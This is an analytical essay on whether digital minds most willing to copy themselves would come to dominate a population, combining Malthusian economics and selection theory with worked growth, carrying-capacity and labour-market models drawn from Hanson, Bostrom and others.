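# Malthusian selection among copyable minds: when the minds that copy themselves most come to dominate a population

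## Copyable minds, population growth and selection

Malthusian selection among copyable minds is a hypothesis about what would happen to a population of minds run as software. Anyone with suitable hardware could copy such a mind, including its skills, memories and values. If some minds were more willing than others to copy themselves, and their copies shared that willingness, the more willing minds would make up a growing fraction of the population. In the strongest version of the hypothesis, they would soon make up nearly all of it, and their numbers would grow until most minds earned barely enough to keep running. The hypothesis combines Thomas Malthus's account of population and income with Charles Darwin's account of natural selection, and much of the dispute is over whether the conditions each requires would hold for software.

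Suppose a thousand uploads exist, each a software model of a particular person's brain. Ten of them are happy to make a copy whenever the copy could earn enough to cover its running costs, and their copies feel the same way. The other 990 would rather not copy themselves. If the willing uploads double in number every month, there are 1,280 of them after seven months, which makes them the majority. After ten months there are 10,240, about 91 percent of the population. This happens even if none of the 990 dies or changes its mind about copying. Seven doublings would take 175 years in a human population that doubled once every 25-year generation.

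### How copying differs from having children

Some copyable minds, or digital minds, start out as people and are called uploads. The economist Robin Hanson described a possible way to make one in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Researchers would first learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or clusters of cells, well enough to predict how each unit's state changes as it interacts with others. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. They wouldn't need to understand how the brain thinks, just as a programmer who knows the language a program is written in can move it to a new machine without understanding how the program works. Hanson expected the model to act like the original person. Some people would doubt that it felt anything, but the population argument depends only on how it behaves.

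An original mind and all the copies descended from it form a lineage. Hanson compared the decision to enlarge a lineage with the decision to have a child, because in both the would-be parent weighs the cost, the life the newcomer could afford, and the value of having another such being. He did not claim to know whether uploads would want copies more or less than people now want children, but he was much more confident that uploads could make copies quickly.

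The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that human couples can produce about one child a year, and that the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Professional training takes more time, whereas a copy of a contract lawyer, to take Hanson's example, already has the original's training. Copying also makes inheritance far more exact. A child gets a reshuffled half of each parent's genes and may not adopt the values it is brought up with, while a copy starts with all of the original's values, and its maker can check it against the original before running it. The two diverge only afterwards, as their experiences differ.

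Hardware and money then limit how fast the population grows. Hanson wrote that an upload population could grow as fast as factories could build machines for it, provided someone could pay the factories. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, made the same point about digital minds in general. Manufacturers can build hardware rapidly as long as its output covers its cost, so population changes that take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. Bostrom's earlier paper put the potential doubling time at days or less. That seems plausible only while spare computers are available. Once copies have filled those, the population can grow no faster than the supply of new computers. The monthly doubling in the case above is only an illustration.

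### Malthus, and why incomes rose anyway

Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. "Population, when unchecked, increases in a geometrical ratio", he wrote, while subsistence increases only in an arithmetical one (reprinted in Fordham University's *Modern History Sourcebook*). Population multiplies by a constant factor in each period, while the food supply grows by a constant amount. A rise in income therefore doesn't last, because better-paid workers raise more surviving children, who grow up and compete for work, and wages fall back. Population grows until income per head only just covers the cost of staying alive, a state called the Malthusian condition. For a copyable mind, that cost would be mostly hardware and energy.

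The theory describes the past well. In *Unified Growth Theory*, the economist Oded Galor (2025) explains what happened in farming societies. New methods of cultivation improved diets, so births rose and deaths fell. Land per person then shrank, and living standards declined until each person had as much to eat as before. Over the 12,000 years before industrialisation, technological advances raised the human population about 400-fold but left income per head near subsistence. Regions with better land or better tools became more crowded and were only temporarily richer.

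The pattern then broke, and average world income per head rose by 1,271 percent between 1820 and 2020, to nearly fourteen times its starting level, according to Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024).

Bostrom notes that average income can rise only when the economy grows faster than the population, as it has for two centuries. He attributes the slower growth of population partly to slow human reproduction and partly to people not trying to have as many descendants as they can. Few men donate sperm as often as sperm banks would accept it, and few women donate eggs, though both would give them more descendants. Humans evolved desires for sex and for taking care of children, but now that birth control exists, these desires no longer produce the largest possible families. Bostrom calls this mismatch between evolved dispositions and the present environment an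 evolutionary disequilibrium. He thought that if technology and society stayed fixed for long enough, people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong aversion to contraception, and that cultural change might produce this result sooner than genetic change.

Birth figures support him about present behaviour. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate world fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19 children per woman, while about 2.20 would keep the population stable. That gap is well within measurement error, but the downward trend is much clearer. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. These figures are not evidence that fertility will recover as selection catches up. Groups with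 very large families, such as the Hutterites, offer a better test of that.

Galor attributes falling fertility to the rising value of education rather than to ill-fitting desires. As technology advanced, education paid better, and parents put their resources into schooling a few children instead of raising many. If that is the main cause, low fertility could last as long as education keeps its value, whereas on Bostrom's account it is a temporary lag. Neither explanation offers much reassurance about copyable minds. A copy is already educated, so its maker does not have to choose between making more copies and educating them, and it needs no pregnancy or childhood. Of the limits on human population growth, only reluctance to reproduce remains, and it varies from one mind to another.

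Malthus granted that there were individual exceptions to the passion between the sexes, but they did not seem to be increasing, and he thought it poor philosophy to infer that an exception would in time become the rule. A mind that likes making copies of itself is an exception that does increase in number, because each copy is another such mind.

### The conditions for selection

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that occurs because some inheritable types leave more descendants or copies than others. In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals differ from one another, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) calls this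 perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so the principles can apply to inheritance through genes or culture and, by the same reasoning, through copying a file.

Variation is the easiest of these conditions to accept. Bostrom thought it safe to assume that at least some people alive today would upload themselves if they could and then make many copies, and the argument requires only a few such people.

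Inheritance among copies would be nearly perfect, because a verified copy does not mutate as genes do. Selection would at first do little more than sort the dispositions of the earliest uploads, so it would matter a great deal who those uploads were. New dispositions could still appear later as copies learned, aged or altered themselves, and Bostrom doubted that a society could prevent this without banning experiment and change altogether.

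Unequal reproduction needs more care, because a mind's willingness to copy itself matters only if it produces copies that last. A mind that wants copies but cannot pay for them, or is legally barred from making them, multiplies no faster than a reluctant one. Reproduction also has to be measured over several generations. Galor cites genealogical records of nearly half a million descendants of the Europeans who settled Quebec between 1608 and 1800. Founders with moderate families, who invested more in each child, had the most descendants after several generations, while the most fertile founders had fewer. Copies might follow the same pattern, with the best-equipped lineages overtaking the most prolific ones.

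Lewontin's principles do not include scarcity. His example was two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its fraction of the total rises, so selection occurs even though neither strain lacks food. Selection and the Malthusian condition can therefore each occur without the other. The ten willing uploads would become the majority even if hardware were plentiful and everyone's income were high. A thousand equally willing uploads would fill every available machine and push incomes down to subsistence without changing the make-up of the population.

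### What it means for minds to share preferences

Selection needs variation, but the minds might all want the same thing. "Shared preferences" can describe at least three situations, which have different consequences.

If all thousand uploads were equally willing to copy themselves, they would double together, and the original ten lineages would remain 1 percent of the total. Selection for willingness would stop, but the population would keep growing, and incomes would reach subsistence sooner than if 990 of the uploads abstained.

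Copies of one mind might share its goals. After seven months, each of the ten willing uploads has a lineage of 128, and all 128 may agree about everything. Their agreement does not remove the difference between those lineages and the 990 other uploads, and may widen it, since members who trust one another can pool their money for further copies. Copying does not guarantee agreement, however. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly.

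Restraint can fail even if everyone wants it. Suppose a thousand uploads would all like their population to stay at a thousand. Hardly anyone would notice one extra copy, but the upload that makes it enjoys the company or the income, and each of the others can reason the same way. Bostrom described this free-rider problem for a population whose members all hope that minds with a taste for play and leisure will survive into the far future. No single contribution makes a visible difference, so everyone spends on something else and those minds disappear. Without enforcement, a wish for a small population doesn't hold anyone back from copying; only a personal distaste for copying does. Even if nearly every upload had that distaste, a single exception could found a lineage that outgrows the rest.

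### Share of the population and share of the resources

The claim that willing copiers would "dominate" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to their population share, the fraction of all minds that belong to their type, or their resource share, the fraction of wealth or hardware they control. Suppose each of the thousand uploads starts with 100 units of wealth, lenders own the machines that the new copies run on, and the copies earn just enough to pay the rent. After seven months, the ten willing lineages make up 56 percent of the population but still hold 1 percent of the original wealth, less than one unit for each mind. They would win every election if each mind had one vote, but their small share of wealth would give them very little say over what anyone builds.

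Bostrom also distinguished a type that loses its resources and dies out from one that keeps its numbers while its share of both population and wealth keeps shrinking. Hanson told readers who did not want many copies of themselves to expect the milder fate, and to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". Bostrom considered even this a disaster, because minds with nothing worth living for would consume resources that others could have put to better use. His later paper with Shulman makes a small share look less alarming for the people who hold it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that if humans kept 0.01 percent of all resources and digital minds had the rest, the result might be at least 90 percent as desirable for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds could create so much wealth. This assumes that someone keeps protecting humans' claim to their share.

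### The main positions

Hanson holds that a few minds willing to copy themselves would soon supply most of the population, working for wages close to the lowest that any of them would accept. Bostrom agrees that a minority bent on multiplying would prevail by default, and concludes that only a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control the process. Defenders of the strategy-stealing idea reply that agents with any long-run goal can copy whatever strategy gains the most resources, so no such goal would be at a disadvantage. Others expect the competition to be among superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Still others think the outcome depends on ownership, since whoever controls the hardware decides how many copies run on it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that societies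 could justifiably limit reproduction by common rules, for example by requiring a bond for each new mind's upkeep or by issuing permits under a quota.

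## How quickly a minority can become the majority, and how resource limits change the result

Ten willing uploads, in a population that began at a thousand, became the majority after seven monthly doublings because the other 990 made no copies. A more realistic majority would also copy itself, but more slowly. How soon a minority overtakes it depends on the growth gap, which is the difference between the two types' growth rates, and on how a hardware shortage affects that gap.

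### The share formula

Suppose one type of mind grows at a constant rate r₁ and another at a constant rate r₂. If they start with A and B members, then at time t they have A × e^(r₁t) and B × e^(r₂t) members, where e is the number 2.718 that mathematicians use to describe continuous growth. Dividing one by the other gives

ratio at time t = starting ratio × e^(growth gap × t)

where the growth gap is r₁ − r₂. The two rates matter only through their difference. A type that grows by 5 percent a year gains on one that grows by 2 percent exactly as fast as a type that shrinks by 1 percent gains on one that shrinks by 4.

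*Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina, 2026) derives this result for replicators in general, meaning anything that copies itself and passes on its traits. It starts from the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows at the type's own growth rate minus the population average. As fast types gain share, the average rises, and types that once grew faster than average begin to lose share. In the long run the fastest type's share approaches 100 percent. The lecture notes *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) add that this holds only if the fastest type was present at the start.

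The speed of selection depends on the difference between two growth rates, so giving only their ratio can mislead. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticised biologists for reporting how many times faster a mutant grows than the original strain. Six of the nine articles Chevin examined gave only this ratio, so readers could not work out how quickly the mutant would spread. Similarly, calling a mind "twice as willing" to copy itself does not show how quickly its lineage will spread. If the others grow by 1 percent a year and the lineage grows by 2 percent, it needs almost 1,400 years to go from one in a million to half the population. If the others double every month and the lineage doubles twice a month, it needs less than two years.

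### From one in a million to half

A type that starts as one millionth of a population must grow about a millionfold relative to the rest, or about 20 doublings, to make up half of it. If its ratio to the rest doubles every month, this takes about 20 months. If it grows 3 percentage points a year faster than the rest, it takes about 460 years (the natural logarithm of a million, 13.8, divided by 0.03). Both differences in growth rate are illustrative, since nobody has measured the growth rate of a digital mind.

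Most of the change comes late. In the 20-month case, the willing type is still below 1 percent of the population after 13 months. It then takes less than seven months to grow from 1 percent to half, and the same time again to reach 99 percent. Anyone who waited to decide what to do until the willing copiers were a noticeable minority would have used up two thirds of the time before they reached half the population.

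The starting share matters much less than the gap. A type that starts at one in a billion needs only ten more months than one that starts at one in a million, and a single willing mind among eight billion would need about 33 months. Halving the gap doubles all of these times. The argument therefore needs the gap to stay open, but it doesn't need a good estimate of how many people would want to copy themselves. That is a modest assumption over 20 months, but over 460 years laws, tastes and technology would have many chances to change the gap. The formula also leaves out the risk that an accident stops a single founder before it makes any copies.

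The same gap in copying rates can produce very different growth in the total population. If the majority makes no copies and the minority doubles every month, the total has only about doubled by the time the minority reaches half. If the majority doubles every month and the minority doubles twice a month, the minority still takes 20 months to reach half, but the total has by then grown about two-millionfold. A hardware shortage would interrupt this second takeover long before then.

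Selection also brings a shortage closer by raising the population's average growth rate. In the replicator equation with constant growth rates, the average rises at a speed equal to the variance of the types' growth rates, a version of what biologists call Fisher's fundamental theorem. Suppose the majority makes no copies, and a minority starts at one in a million and doubles monthly. The population grows by less than 1 percent in the first 13 months, but more than sixtyfold between months 20 and 27. Hardware that looked plentiful for more than a year could therefore run out within weeks.

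All of this assumes that a type's growth rate does not depend on how common the type is. Bratus and colleagues also analyse a population in which each type's growth rate is proportional to its own share. The only survivor is the type with the largest product of growth coefficient and starting share, so a type with twice the coefficient of its only rival must start with more than a third of the population to win. Something similar could happen if minds found work mainly through others of their own lineage, and a willing copier that started at one in a million would then have no chance. Bratus and colleagues also describe a hypercycle, a ring in which each type needs the one before it in order to reproduce, and in which no type dies out. In a large open market, neither kind of dependence seems likely to hold strictly, because a copy could rent a machine and sell its work however rare its type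 was.

### A ceiling that slows every type in proportion

The usual starting point for modelling a limit is the logistic equation, in which a population's growth rate falls steadily as its numbers rise and reaches zero at a ceiling called the carrying capacity. For copyable minds, the ceiling could be the number of machines available. Suppose that nobody ever deletes a mind, and that a shortage of machines slows all copying in the same proportion. When half the machines are full, every type copies at half its normal rate, so the difference between their rates also halves. When all the machines are full, copying stops and each type's share of the population stays fixed.

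They freeze at a level that depends on how much room there was to grow. Take ten minds that copy twice as fast as the other 990. Because the shortage slows both types equally, whenever the slower type has multiplied by some factor x, the faster type has multiplied by x². If there is room for 100,000 minds, a hundredfold increase, growth stops when

10x² + 990x = 100,000

which gives an x of about 62. The population ends with roughly 61,500 slow minds and 38,500 fast ones, so the minority has gone from 1 percent to about 38.5 percent and never becomes the majority. With room for ten million minds, a ten-thousandfold increase, x is about 952 and the fast type ends at about 90.6 percent.

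To reach exactly half, the fast type needs room for the population to grow 196-fold. If it started at one in a million instead of one in a hundred, it would need room for about two-millionfold growth. A proportional ceiling therefore protects a majority considerably against a very rare type if the majority is also copying itself and filling machines, but very little if the majority makes no copies. If the 990 stay at 990, room for 2,000 minds is enough to give the lineages of the willing ten a majority, and room for 100,000 gives them 99 percent.

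Chevin simulated a similar case with two strains that grow by 8 and 9 percent per generation and share a carrying capacity of 100,000. Selection weakened as the population approached that limit and then stopped. Martin and Steinsaltz (2026), in *Evolution of Fast and Slow Life Histories in Resource-Constrained Populations*, found that selection can still stop when individuals die. In their model, the types settle at fixed shares as long as births and deaths scale together, so that a type that reproduces twice as fast also dies twice as fast. The equations then give the same 38.5 and 90.6 percent.

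Shares that have stopped changing can change again when empty machines become available. If factories later produced ten times as many machines, the fast type in the first example would rise from 38.5 to about 73 percent as the population filled them. A disaster that destroyed nine tenths of both types would have the same effect, because the survivors would then copy themselves into the empty machines. Martin and Steinsaltz show that mass deaths of this kind help faster types, while the ordinary randomness of births and deaths in a full population slightly helps slower ones. The two effects can balance at an intermediate speed, which is higher when disasters are more frequent or more severe.

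A population of uploads might have very few deaths. Bostrom noted that uploads would not age, and that keeping backups in several places should make accidental death very rare. However, a mind that could no longer pay for its machine might still lose it, and whether that happens matters a great deal to the result.

### A ceiling with turnover

A population can stop growing because its members reproduce less or because more of them die. *Branching-Time Signatures of Growth Regime in Tumor Birth-Death Models* (2026) compares two models of a tumour that level off along the same growth curve. In one, crowding slows cell division, while in the other, cells keep dividing at the old rate and deaths rise to match, so new cells continually replace old ones. Counting cells would not be enough to tell the two apart. Likewise, if the number of digital minds stopped rising, that would not show that selection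 among them had stopped.

Turnover can preserve the difference in growth rates between types. If crowding takes five percentage points off every type's growth rate, the difference between any two types stays the same. *On the asymptotic behavior of the solutions to the replicator equation* (2009) makes the general point that population shares follow the same equation whenever crowding changes all growth rates by an equal amount. Even if the total population is constant, the faster type grows while the slower one shrinks.

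In Hardin (1960), *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the biologist Garrett Hardin explained this with an imaginary savings bank that pays one depositor 2 percent interest and another 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, drawing on each account in proportion to its size. This doesn't change the ratio between the accounts, but the interest does, and eventually the depositor earning 2.01 percent has everything. If the accounts start equal, it takes about 47,000 years for that depositor to hold 99 percent of the savings.

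Hardin summed up the ecological rule as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". If two populations live in the same place, do not interbreed and need exactly the same things, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other dies out. Armstrong and McGehee (1980), in *Competitive Exclusion*, trace the mathematical version to Vito Volterra in 1928. They note that later authors extended it to any number of species, stating that no more species can coexist than there are resources limiting them.

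In Hardin's bank, the faster grower wins because crowding takes the same fraction from everyone. When competitors live off a shared resource, crowding makes that resource scarcer, and some types may cope with scarcity better than others. How fast a type grows at high incomes is then a poor guide to whether it wins. Suppose that minds share a fixed total income. "Eager" minds copy themselves readily when incomes are high, but they need $10 a day to break even, which means making just enough copies to replace the minds whose machines are switched off. "Frugal" minds respond less to high incomes but break even at $8. Invented monthly growth rates illustrate the result.

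| Income per mind per day | Eager type | Frugal type |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20% | 12% |
| $12 | 4% | 4% |
| $10 | 0% | 2% |
| $8 | −4% | 0% |

The eager type grows faster while income per mind is above $12 a day. As the population grows, income per mind falls, and below $12 the frugal type grows faster. At $10 the eager type stops growing but the frugal type doesn't, so income keeps falling and the eager type starts to shrink. Income settles at $8, where only the frugal type can maintain its numbers. With a gap of four percentage points a month between the two growth rates, the ratio of eager to frugal minds falls by a factor of 1,000 in about 14 years. The population also becomes larger and poorer, since a total income of $80,000 a day supports 8,000 minds at $10 each but 10,000 at $8.

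The ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward Wilson, whom Martin and Steinsaltz quote, wrote that in crowded conditions the types able to replace themselves "at the lowest food level will win". Martin and Steinsaltz prove a version of this for two types that use a resource in the same way but have different birth and death rates. The type that wins is the one whose members would average more offspring over a lifetime if resources were unlimited. For example, a mind that could make two copies a month and lasts ten months would make 20 copies, while one that could make five a month but lasts only three months would make 15. The second type grows more than twice as fast when resources are plentiful, but it loses when they are scarce because each mind needs more resources to replace itself within its shorter life.

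Argasinski (2013), in *The nest site lottery*, reached a similar conclusion for populations that stay at a stable size because most of the young die: selection leads to the strategy with the most newborns per adult death. When types tie on this measure, Argasinski found that selection favours the type with the highest turnover, while in Martin and Steinsaltz's model chance favours the slower type unless mass deaths are common enough. This disagreement may matter little for minds, since two lineages with different skills and tastes would probably not tie exactly.

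Experiments give the general rule some support. Hardin described more than a decade of work by Thomas Park and colleagues, who kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always eliminated the other, although under some conditions the winner varied. *Microbial experiments reveal surprising tradeoff* reports that slower-growing bacteria were the better competitors in dense populations, but warns against treating this as universal. The most prolific copiers would not necessarily be the least frugal. A mind that cared about little except having copies might accept a very low income, and it would then win whether machines were plentiful or scarce.

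Hardin also warned that the exclusion principle is hard to test by itself, because when two species coexist, its defenders can always look for a difference in their needs that they had missed. Such differences would certainly exist among minds. A lineage of lawyers and a lineage of engineers both need hardware but sell different services, and each additional lawyer lowers lawyers' pay more than engineers' pay, so both lineages could last. But specialisation would not protect a willingness to live well or a reluctance to copy, because lawyers who could break even on less would still displace other lawyers.

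Turnover harms minds that refuse to copy themselves much more than a proportional ceiling does. If 1 percent of the 990 reluctant uploads lose their machines each month and nobody replaces them, half are gone in less than six years. To survive in such a world, they must either make some copies or ensure that nobody can switch them off.

### Secure ownership of all resources

Minds would have that security if they owned the machines they run on. Suppose all hardware has an owner, the law protects this ownership perfectly, and nobody sells or gives hardware away. A type can then fill only its own machines with copies, however fast it multiplies.

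A lineage can still greatly increase its share of the population without any transfer of wealth, by running each mind on less hardware. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose one lineage owns 1,000 of 100,000 units of hardware. The other owners run one mind per unit, which makes 99,000 minds. The lineage needs only a thousandth of a unit per mind, so it runs a million minds and makes up 91 percent of the population with 1 percent of the hardware. If the other owners ran only 990 minds between them and used the rest of their hardware for other purposes, the lineage would make up 99.9 percent of the population, still with 1 percent of the hardware.

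Competition would continue within the lineage's 1 percent. If its members had to compete for machines, the more frugal would displace the less frugal and the population would rise further. But lineages no longer compete with each other for hardware, so one need not exclude the others. Their shares of resources could change only through new resources or through things the example rules out, such as trade, gifts and theft. Over longer periods, differences in saving and in returns on risky investments would also matter.

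Bostrom accepted that strict property rights might protect what less competitive minds already owned, but doubted that enforcement would stay perfect. Stronger competitors might seize property or get governments to pass laws that favoured them. Such laws would be more likely if each mind had a vote. Because minds can change after they are copied, a few owners might also come to prefer copying, and their property would then pass to the competitive type without anyone breaking a law.

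Even if property rights broke down, the less efficient type would not necessarily go extinct. Bostrom observed that competing plants and animals cannot form strategic alliances, whereas advanced minds could, and might be able to commit to them permanently. Some minds with tastes that use a lot of resources could join the winning side and remain protected afterwards. Competitive exclusion therefore predicts the outcome of a war between such minds less reliably than the outcome of competition between bacteria.

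### Expansion into space

A final way around scarcity would be to keep finding new resources. Bostrom considered the most favourable case, in which a civilisation expands in every direction at the speed of light. It controls a sphere whose radius grows in proportion to time. If matter is spread evenly, new resources arrive in proportion to the sphere's surface, or t², and the total grows as t³. Unrestricted copying makes the population grow exponentially, like Malthus's geometrical increase, so it eventually outgrows resources that increase only at a polynomial rate such as t³.

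A quantity proportional to t³ grows at a rate of 3/t, which is about 3 percent a year after a century, 1 percent after 300 years and 0.3 percent after a thousand. So a population that grows by a steady 1 percent a year has rising resources per head for 300 years and falling ones after that. By year 1,000, each member has only about 3 percent of what members had at the peak. If the population doubled every month instead, the peak would come after a little more than four months. Bostrom concluded that a welfare programme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income, and let uploads copy themselves without limit, would soon go bankrupt however fast the economy grew.

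Lower running costs would postpone the shortage, but they would have to keep falling at a constant percentage rate forever to prevent it. Expansion into new territory would also affect which minds did well. In Martin and Steinsaltz's model, faster reproduction is an advantage there until the population has used up the spare resources. So fast copiers would tend to do best near the frontier, and minds with low break-even incomes would tend to do best in regions that had already filled up. Secure ownership would do little to decide who got the frontier, because nobody would own it yet. Bostrom thought that minds that liked leisure might claim some of this territory, but that more efficient competitors would eventually reach the rest before them.

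## The case that a few willing copiers will dominate

A lineage can grow only as fast as someone pays for its hardware. In his 1994 paper, Hanson argued that the labour market would provide the money. A copy with a marketable skill can support itself from its first day, and while wages are high it can also repay whoever bought its hardware. So willing uploads would only need to find the copies' expected wages acceptable, without having to be rich or to want copies for their own sake.

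### One lawyer's decision

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more minds like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her possessions, spouse and job, and the copy would start without them. Hanson suggests she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. Since the copy could also work as a contract lawyer, this would require its wages, plus interest on any savings she gave it, to cover some minimum standard of living.

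She may not need anyone to pay for the copy. If lawyers' wages are well above her minimum, the copy could start life owing the price of its own hardware and still be glad to exist. The original or any other investor could make the loan. Hanson suggested that the arrangement might be more like a joint investment, with the lender sharing the risk. Lenders would have to weigh that risk carefully, because a copy that borrows while lawyers earn 100 may be unable to repay once thousands of other copies have pushed the wage down.

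In practice the lawyer might like the company of her copies and dislike competing with them for work. Hanson argued that these feelings would only raise or lower the income at which she was willing to make copies. Her copies would share that threshold, so she and they would keep copying until the wage fell to it. If several lawyers did this, the one with the lowest threshold would continue after the others had stopped, and the wage would end up near her threshold. Many of the original lawyers would lose their places even though the total number of lawyers had risen, and a large fraction of the profession would be copies of one upload.

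Hanson granted that most uploads might reject this reasoning, but that would not stop the process, because employers and lenders need only the few who accept it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), discussing Hanson's later book, said that even if 99 percent of people were morally horrified, the economy could use copies of the 1 percent who had no objection.

The wage in this argument is pay for a given amount of work, not for time worked. A lawyer who wants 20 a day is cheaper than one who wants 12 if she does twice as much work. A more skilled lineage can therefore win even if another would accept lower daily pay.

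### A profession of a thousand lawyers

Suppose 1,000 uploads work as lawyers and earn 100 each. Ten of them will accept copies at a wage of 12, which includes the payments on the copy's machine. The other 990 never copy themselves. How many lawyers find work at 12 depends on how much more legal work clients buy when it becomes cheaper. If employment rises with the inverse square of the wage, halving the wage quadruples the number of jobs, and

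workers at a wage of 12 = 1,000 × (100/12)² ≈ 69,400

Even if all of the other 990 stay and accept a wage of 12, the ten lineages supply about 68,500 workers, or 98.6 percent of the profession. If employment rises only with the inverse square root of the wage, there are about 2,900 jobs, and the ten lineages fill about 1,900 of them, or 66 percent. They would have a majority with any exponent above about 0.32.

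These shares are minimums, because some of the 990 would probably quit. If half of them left in the second case, copies would take their places and the ten lineages would supply 83 percent. If clients bought no extra legal work at any price, the willing lawyers could expand only into jobs that others gave up.

A footnote in Hanson's paper describes a standard model that shows roughly how demand for labour might respond across a whole economy. In this model, output is a product of powers of labour and other capital. If labour receives two thirds of income and the amount of other capital is fixed, employment is proportional to the inverse cube of the wage. A workforce of 1,000 would grow to about 579,000 at a wage of 12, and the ten lineages would make up 99.8 percent of it. A single profession could run out of customers much sooner, since clients want only so many contracts.

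The example assumes that all the lawyers do equally good work, machines stay available at a constant price, lenders can lend freely and no law limits copying. It also applies one demand formula to an eightfold fall in wages, which is well outside ordinary experience. The 98.6 percent figure is therefore much less certain than it looks, but the ten would still gain a majority for a wide range of demand.

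Finally, the argument assumes that the ten compete with one another. Hanson wrote in a footnote that there must be enough willing uploads that they cannot effectively conspire to keep wages high. Each new copy lowers everyone's wages. A lineage acting alone would mostly ignore that loss, but a cartel would take it into account. The ten could, for example, agree to make only as many copies as would maximise their combined earnings above 12 per worker, while the other 990 stayed.

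| Employment rises with | Ten compete: wage | Ten compete: their share | Ten collude: wage | Ten collude: their share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse square of the wage | 12 | 98.6% | 23 | 95% |
| Inverse square root of the wage | 12 | 66% | 42 | 36% |

Collusion keeps wages up in both cases, but it leaves the ten in the minority only when demand responds weakly. Collusion would also be hard to maintain, because at a wage of 23, any member of the cartel could gain 11 a year by secretly making one more copy, and any newly uploaded lawyer willing to work for less could undercut them all.

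### Creative work, slow hiring and limited demand

Hanson conceded that copies of one person would tend to think alike, which could be a disadvantage in creative trades. He thought this sameness might help in contract law, especially in building a reputation, because a client who liked one copy's work would know what to expect from the next. A firm that needed ten ways of thinking could copy a team of ten, and Hanson expected people who worked well together to copy themselves as a team. A need for diversity would therefore increase the number of successful lineages, but it would not require anything close to a thousand. It would also reduce the demand for copies in some trades, because the millionth copy of a novelist would probably add very little to what the first hundred had written.

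Displaced workers could not easily escape by changing profession. If another trade paid enough to cover an upload's minimum expenses and the cost of training, a copy could borrow the money, train once and then make copies that already had the skill. Ten thousand copies might split the cost of that training, while a displaced worker who made no copies would have to pay all of it.

Hiring would still take time. Hanson noted that every job is a little different and that people learn most of their work from their colleagues. At first those colleagues would mostly be ordinary humans working at human speed, so there would be little point in paying for faster hardware. Uploads without good bodies would also struggle with physical work, and Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. These limits would narrow the growth gap but not reverse it, because slow hiring doesn't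 lead reluctant uploads to copy themselves. The delay could matter more in politics than in the labour market, since voters and governments would have longer to respond.

Wages might not fall immediately. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson modelled an economy in which computers first do the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. This makes people more productive in the remaining jobs, so human wages rise. Wages start to fall only when computers take over most jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* similarly argues that artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do any work a human can do, would push wages down by adding workers, unless other capital or technology keeps pace. A period of rising wages would make little difference to the population argument. Strong demand would keep copies prosperous for longer, but it would also give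 willing lineages more jobs to fill.

Machines might also take much of the work before uploads arrive. Hanson's scenario assumes that people learn to copy brains before they can build human-level AI. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he said AI would need another two to four centuries to match humans in most areas at the rate of progress researchers had described to him. AI has since advanced faster than that. His later Overcoming Bias post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, defends the scenario as still relevant even if uploads earn only 10 percent of world income soon after they appear. The scenario still seems right about the composition of the upload population, since a few lineages could fill nearly all the jobs left for uploads. But if AI systems did the rest of the work, those lineages would receive less than a tenth of world income,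 and it would be strange to say that they dominate.

### Investors and the advantage of being early

Rare minds that accept low wages could take many rounds of copying to become common, but investors could look for them directly. Hanson expected lenders to seek out the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because those people would be the most likely to repay. A lender who interviewed candidates and financed only the willing ones would start with a population in which everyone was willing, and so would skip the 20 or so doublings that a one-in-a-million type needs to catch up. Lending would also widen the gap in growth rates, because the money would go to the types that were already growing fastest.

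The economist Bryan Caplan asked in Econlib (2016) why investors who copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity wouldn't choose the most robot-like people. Hanson would presumably answer that they want the most productive people, who may not be docile. His 1994 paper does mention that investors might change an upload's values with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, restarting from the same saved state after each failure. Hanson didn't advocate this, and he suspected that people already differed enough to make it unnecessary.

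The argument about investors assumes that lenders can recover their money. Hanson suggested that they might lend to a whole lineage at once, or refuse credit to any upload if another copy in its family had defaulted on purpose, but acknowledged that the law would have to allow such arrangements. Suppose the law didn't, and every new lawyer had to put down a deposit of 176 before anyone would rent it a machine. A lawyer who earned 100 a year and spent 12 could save the deposit for a copy in two years. At a wage of 34 this would take eight years, and at 12 it would be impossible. Restrictions on lending would therefore slow the last stage of the process most, and might keep wages well above the lowest that anyone would accept.

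Hanson also thought the first uploads might gain a lasting advantage. If scanning a brain cost far more than copying an upload, employers would rather copy an upload they already had than pay to scan a stranger. If hardware were cheap enough to run the first uploads very fast, they might gain a great deal of experience before others arrived, and employers would know what they could do. Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might then fill almost every kind of job. Hanson argued that delaying the technology would increase their lead and make the outcome less equal, because computers would keep improving in the meantime.

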